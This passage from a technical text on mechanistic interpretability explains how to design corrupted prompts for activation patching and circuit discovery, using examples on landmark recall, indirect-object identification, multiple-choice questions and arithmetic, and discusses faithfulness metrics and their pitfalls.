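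Wu and colleagues had a similar difficulty with models trained with very few nonzero weights. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so they could not tell whether the models had merged their mechanisms or were reusing the same few neurons for several purposes.

Comparing individual neurons makes overlap between unrelated tasks less of a problem, but Li and Subramani's figure of 3.9% shows how much neurons vary between examples. A researcher who compares corruptions neuron by neuron should use the same clean prompts for both, because otherwise most of the difference could come from the examples.

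## What makes a corruption match the behavior under study?

A corruption matches a behavior if it changes what the researcher is studying and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives nearly the same rule, that the corrupted input should remove the relevant information and otherwise stay as similar as possible. The rule is hard to follow because an edit usually changes more than the researcher intended, so it helps to check several narrower conditions.

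### The conditions

The corruption must change the answer. Changing the Eiffel Tower prompt to "The Louvre is in" doesn't work because both landmarks are in Paris. The answers r and r' are then the same, which leaves no difference to divide among the components.

The corruption must also change the variable under study. A researcher studying how a model recalls a landmark's location might change "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Eiffel Tower opened in". The answer changes from "Paris" to a year, but the landmark stays the same. The scores will show how the model determines what kind of answer to give, and components that only process the name will score zero.

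The corrupted prompt should change only what the behavior under study depends on. If the clean prompt asks for a landmark's city, "Mount Fuji is in" changes the landmark, but the model may well answer "Japan", so the pair also mixes in a choice between a city and a country. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, each extra difference between the prompts is another candidate explanation. Token positions also have to match, and adding even an irrelevant sentence to one prompt shifts every token after it.

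Both prompts should be text that the model processes normally. Swapping the nouns in "The dog chased the ball" keeps every word but produces an implausible sentence, "The ball chased the dog." Some components might respond to its implausibility instead of to who chased what.

Finally, the corrupted prompt needs a usable r'. If one prompt asks for the location of the Statue of Liberty and the other for that of India Gate, the answers are "New York" and "New Delhi", which both begin with "New". If "New" is a single token, the logit difference between the answers' first tokens is always zero. A pair also fails if the model doesn't favor r' on the corrupted prompt, for instance because several continuations are reasonable.

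*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) deals with this last problem by listing the same possible answers in both prompts. In one pair, the model has to name the country whose capital is Rome in one prompt and Paris in the other, choosing from France, Spain, the UK, Italy, Egypt or "unknown". This makes the answers easy to compare, but the model now has to pick an item from a list, so the scores may reflect components that do this and have no role in ordinary factual recall.

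### When the conditions conflict

Often no comparable word has the right number of tokens. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library that can build prompt pairs from a researcher's own data. If it has access to the model's tokenizer, it drops pairs of unequal length by default. This keeps the comparison clean but can leave an unrepresentative sample, such as only landmarks with short names. Another setting pads the corrupted question with neutral tokens, which keeps the pair but adds a new difference. Noise is a fallback. CircuitKIT also has two methods that find circuits from clean prompts alone, but these lack the contrast with a chosen foil.

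The length requirement can determine which models a researcher studies. In *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose names that are a single token in all of their models. They could not do this with numbers, because Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 split them into digits, so they left both models out of the circuit comparison on arithmetic.

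In IOI, no single replacement for S2 both removes the repetition and leaves a usable r'. Using an unrelated name removes the repetition, but the prompt then has no right answer. Using the indirect object gives the prompt a right answer, but a name is still repeated.

### One multiple-choice question under three corruptions

MIB's multiple-choice questions state the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to find the matching option and output its letter. The table shows one question and three corruptions of it.

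| Corruption | Statement before the question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Salmon meat is pink | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. pink | D |
| Reordered options | Salmon meat is pink | A. gray, B. black, C. pink, D. white | C |
| New letters | Salmon meat is pink | E. gray, Z. black, F. white, L. pink | L |
| New color | Salmon meat is yellow | A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. yellow | D |

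Reordering the options isolates how the model tracks which option is right. But moving "pink" from fourth place to third also changes its letter from D to C, so patching can't separate components that track position from those that track the letter.

Replacing the letters changes only the labels, so "pink" stays in fourth place. Components that find the option with the right color behave the same way in both runs, so their effects should largely cancel out, leaving the step from the chosen option to its letter.

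The new color changes what the model has to look for. Mueller and colleagues describe this corruption as changing the correct answer, but it changes the correct color and not the letter that the model outputs. Since the answer is D on both prompts, there is no r' for a logit difference. Changing the statement to "Salmon meat is white" and keeping the original options would fix this. The answer would then move from D to C, the prompts would differ in one word, and patching would isolate how the model matches the statement to an option.

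MIB also combines the new order with new letters, giving "E. gray, Z. black, F. pink, L. white" and the answer F. This lets a researcher separate position from letter by copying an internal value from this prompt into the original one. The model should answer C, the third letter in the original list, if the value represents the position of the right option, and F if it represents the letter itself. With reordering alone, the model should answer C in both cases.

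Mueller and colleagues ran this kind of test on school science questions in the same format. They trained a method to find the part of the internal state that carries each variable, then swapped only that part between prompts. At the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B, the model gave the predicted answer 84% of the time for position and 99% for the letter. This is good evidence that the model represents the two separately, at least at some point in its computation.

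Unfamiliar letters cause their own trouble. The next table gives the models' accuracy on the color questions.

| Model | Original | Reordered | Numbered 1 to 4 | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Almost half of the random-letter prompts would therefore give Qwen no usable r'. On the easier science questions, Qwen's accuracy with random letters was 26%, about the same as guessing. Numbering the options is a safer way to change the labels.

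Patching scores also depend on whether the corruption changes labels or content. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* compared two corruptions, one that moved the correct symbol and one that moved the correct content. The experiment restored the full internal state at the line break after an option, matching options by their symbol. In Llama-3.2 3B, this recovered 94% of the gap in the right answer's logit when the symbol had moved, but only 18% when the content had moved. In Qwen3-8B, it recovered 72% when the symbol had moved and 91% when the content had moved. The paper suggests that the Llama model's states at these positions depend more on the surrounding content, so inserting one next to the wrong option does harm.

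### Does the corrupted prompt define the task?

Mueller and colleagues state that the counterfactual input, their term for the corrupted prompt, largely defines the task. In their example, a random name replaces one of the original names in an IOI prompt. The task is then to prefer the indirect object to a random name, which differs from simply producing the indirect object.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) claim in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it. Specifying an ablation means choosing the replacement values, whether to replace whole components or single connections, at which token positions, and in which of the two runs. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. Two researchers with identical prompt pairs can therefore still be testing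 different tasks if their ablations differ.

The replacement value determines what information the circuit receives without computing it. Activations from a similar prompt preserve whatever the two prompts share, such as the basic grammar. Zeros remove that information too, so a circuit that passes when activations come from a similar prompt may fail when they are set to zero, even if it is right about how the model chooses between the two answers.

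Mueller and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using either corrupted prompts or mean activations, then tested both sets of circuits with corrupted prompts. The average gap from perfect faithfulness was 0.03 for the circuits found with corrupted prompts and 0.29 for those found with mean activations, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Qwen-2.5, the first two figures were much closer, at 0.15 and 0.18. Mueller and colleagues had expected corrupted prompts to do better, partly because the test also used them. The mean-activation circuits may explain a different behavior better than the one this test measures.

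The same name can refer to different corruptions. Miller and colleagues use "ABC" for IOI prompts with three new names, such as "Gary", "Nora" and "Naomi". In MIB, "ABC" keeps the first two names and replaces only the third. If the toy model of steering and copying heads is right, denoising a steering head can restore the answer with MIB's version but not with Miller and colleagues' version, because the latter doesn't contain the name to copy. A paper that reports patching scores should print at least one full pair of prompts.

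Fixing the pairs in advance makes methods comparable. In a competition built on MIB, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues evaluated them all with the benchmark's own corrupted prompts (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). But such a ranking shows which methods best explain those particular contrasts, and a method gets little credit for finding a component that the model uses in the same way on both prompts.

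The choice of corruption, along with the output metric, largely determines what the researcher measures, though not how the model works.

### Arithmetic and logic pairs from 2026

Three recent ways of corrupting a calculation show how differently researchers can meet the same conditions.

Li and Subramani pair an addition problem such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =" with another problem chosen at random. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) also uses an unrelated expression, with the same structure and number of tokens. Both prompts in a pair ask for a sum, so the contributions of components that only recognize the request for addition cancel out. Components that depend on the numbers can all receive attribution, whether they read the digits, carry a one or output the result.

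The sum of two random numbers is therefore an arbitrary foil. Comparing it with 110, the right answer to 47 + 63, doesn't explain why the model avoided a typical mistake such as 100, which it would get by forgetting to carry. For that question, MIB has a narrower pair, 27 + 64 = 91 and 21 + 60 = 81. The numbers being added have the same tens digits in both prompts, and both answers end in 1, so the answers differ only because the first sum carries a one.

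de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, keep the numbers and flip the sign, as in "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =". Now the operation changes, and components that merely read the numbers cancel out. At the first number they cancel exactly, because the prompts are identical up to the sign.

De Varda and colleagues compared sums in digits with sums spelled out in English, Spanish and Italian, which models often get wrong. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 87.4% with digits and 6.8% in Italian. Scoring with the correct answers would have favored components that promote an answer the model doesn't give. So they made the unusual choice of using the model's own answers to the two prompts as r and r'. They measured the model's preference between these answers and dropped pairs with identical answers or unequal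 token lengths.

This gives a usable r' even when the model is bad at the task, but it changes what the scores explain. If the model answers 61 and 25, the scores explain why it answered 61 rather than 25, and the reason may have little to do with adding. Their results justify some caution, because models seem to rely on different components when they get a sum wrong. In every combination of model and language with at least 30 correct answers, the components that mattered most for sums in digits had higher total scores on correctly solved problems than on the others.

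For Boolean logic, Li and Subramani change one element, chosen at random from those that flip the truth value. For example, "Evaluate: true and (false or true) =" is true, but becomes false if "and" replaces "or" or if "false" replaces the last "true". Either change produces a pair of prompts that differ in one word and have opposite answers. However, some pairs test how the model uses an operator and others test how it uses a value, and averaging over them combines the two.

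The models' poor accuracy on this task is a bigger problem. The five models scored between 57% and 88%, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. If the weakest model is equally accurate on clean and corrupted prompts and its errors are independent, it would get both prompts right in only about a third of the pairs (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32). This may be one reason disabling the Boolean circuits did little more harm than disabling random components. Using the model's own answers, as the sign-flip study did, would at least have shown which pairs had a real contrast.

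### Corruptions that change the answer and corruptions that keep it

CircuitKIT can also write the corrupted prompts. Seth and colleagues divide its main strategies by their intended effect on the answer:

| Strategy | What it changes | Intended effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | A name, for another of the same type | Changes it |
| Token swap | A word, for a one-token word of the same part of speech | Changes it |
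| Role swap | Who acts and who is acted on | Changes it |
| Paraphrase | The wording | Keeps it |
| Distractor | Adds an irrelevant sentence | Keeps it |

Researchers use corruptions that change the answer to find a circuit, then test it with ones that preserve the answer. If a circuit explains how a model recalls the location of a landmark, it should still work when the researcher rewords the question. CircuitKIT divides the circuit's score on the altered prompts by its original score, so a value near 1 means the alteration made little difference. A paraphrase would not help find the circuit because it leaves no difference in answers to trace, and CircuitKIT warns users about such pairs.

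This division is useful, but a pair whose prompts have the same answer can still be informative. In IOI, swapping the first two names turns "John, Mary … John" into "Mary, John … John", and the answer to both is "Mary". Suppose a head steers the model away from the position where the repeated name first occurred. That position is the first name in the original prompt and the second in the altered one. Copying the head's output from the altered prompt into the original would steer the model away from "Mary", and the answer could change to "John". MIB includes this corruption for studying variables such as this position. For such a pair, the normalized score is unusable, but the raw change in the logit difference can still be used.

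The requirement that a corruption change the answer applies to methods that divide the difference in output between two runs among the model's components. A researcher who noises one component and predicts a particular new answer does not need this condition.

### Did the corruption take effect?

A corruption strategy is named for its intended effect, which a given prompt pair may not have. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre doesn't change the answer if the prompt asks for the city, and a careless paraphrase can change an answer it was meant to preserve. The basic check is to run the model on both prompts and compare the logits of r and r' before patching anything. CircuitKIT includes this check in its dataset tests, along with checks of token counts, repeated pairs and whether the model answers correctly often enough, and then grades the data green, yellow or red. Later, it marks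 a faithfulness score as invalid if the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is close to zero or has the wrong sign.

Research on damaged prompts shows why the check is necessary. Garg and Beck tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science, reading and common-sense questions. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer choices and the answer itself unchanged. The models often still gave the right answer. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, scrambling their spelling did less, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. Questions about a passage were the easiest to disrupt.

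These corruptions were supposed to preserve the answer, so recovery was the correct behavior. It shows that damaging a prompt doesn't necessarily remove the information in it, because the surrounding words may be enough to reconstruct what is missing. It isn't evidence that a model would ignore a well-formed swap such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower", which leaves nothing to repair.

Recovery could also make patching results misleading. In Garg and Beck's experiments, restoring clean activations at the damaged words had large effects in early layers. The effects then moved to undamaged positions and finally to the last token. Some components found with a damaged prompt might therefore help repair text but play no special role on the clean prompt.

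Garg and Beck tested how well a linear approximation predicts the effect of moving the model's internal state from its clean value to its corrupted value. For the full change, the error was about eight times as large on prompts where the model failed as on prompts where it recovered. Attribution patching, a gradient method, uses the same kind of approximation, so it may be least accurate on the pairs where the corruption works.

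An average can hide these failures. If half of the pairs have a gap of 8 and the other half have no gap, the mean is still 4. Checking each pair and reporting how many were dropped is better, since the remaining pairs may not be typical of the behavior. Even a large gap doesn't show that the corruption matches the behavior, because almost any damage can hurt a prediction. The study of repeated protein segments addressed this by applying the same corruption to a control segment outside the repeat.

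### Narrow changes to explore, wide changes to confirm

Based on what patching can detect, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when looking for components and a wide range of changes when testing a proposed circuit.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" only if component A identifies the Eiffel Tower and component B registers the request for a location. As in any AND arrangement, restoring A alone brings the answer back only if B is still clean, so denoising is more sensitive when the corruption changes only the landmark. Noising tends to be too sensitive. When the corruption changes much of the prompt, replacing almost any component can break the answer, so a broken answer is weak evidence of what that component does. With a narrower corruption, fewer components affect the answer when replaced.

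Suppose the researcher concludes that A is the whole circuit and tests this by corrupting everything else. The circuit passes with the landmark pair because B has the same value in both prompts, so corrupting it changes nothing. A wider corruption gives B the wrong value, so the model answers incorrectly and the researcher learns that the circuit is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore want the confirming prompts to vary every variable in the proposed circuit.

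They present this as a rule of thumb from experience and don't report an experiment comparing the two strategies. But the advice follows from how patching works, and later results support its second half. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks while keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on another. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, just one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. A circuit confirmed on one kind of prompt may therefore fail on another.

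Rai and colleagues also found a risk in using a wide range of prompts. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and one found on the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixture had produced one circuit containing parts of two mechanisms, and its high faithfulness did not reveal this. Varied prompts help find what a circuit lacks, but researchers should also report the results for each kind of prompt separately.

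### Does choosing the corruption build in the answer?

The researcher chooses how the two prompts differ, and that choice determines some of the patching results in advance. Every position before the prompts diverge scores zero, and if the researcher swaps landmarks, the highest-scoring components will have something to do with landmarks.

The corruption doesn't determine which components are involved, how many there are, or whether they form a compact group. Researchers corrupted letter-counting prompts for Qwen2.5-3B in three ways and found no specialized heads with any of them. The combined corruption in MIB shows this even more clearly. The model should answer C if a patched value represents position and F if it represents the letter, but it could have given neither answer.

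The objection is more serious for variables that the researcher never thought of. In the salmon question, "pink" is both the right option and the only option that appears in the question. Reordering the options moves both properties together, so no amount of patching with the original pair can distinguish a component that evaluates answers from one that only detects a repeated word. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* raises this problem for its own color questions and repeats the analysis on science questions, where the model usually needs knowledge to find the right option.

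Researchers may also be tempted to try several corruptions and publish the one with the neatest circuit. Choosing the corruption before seeing any scores prevents this. As further safeguards, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing the circuit on families of prompts that were not used to find it and patching unrelated internal states as a control. If the unrelated patches restore the answer about as well as the proposed components do, the researcher has probably found a general effect of patching rather than the mechanism in question.
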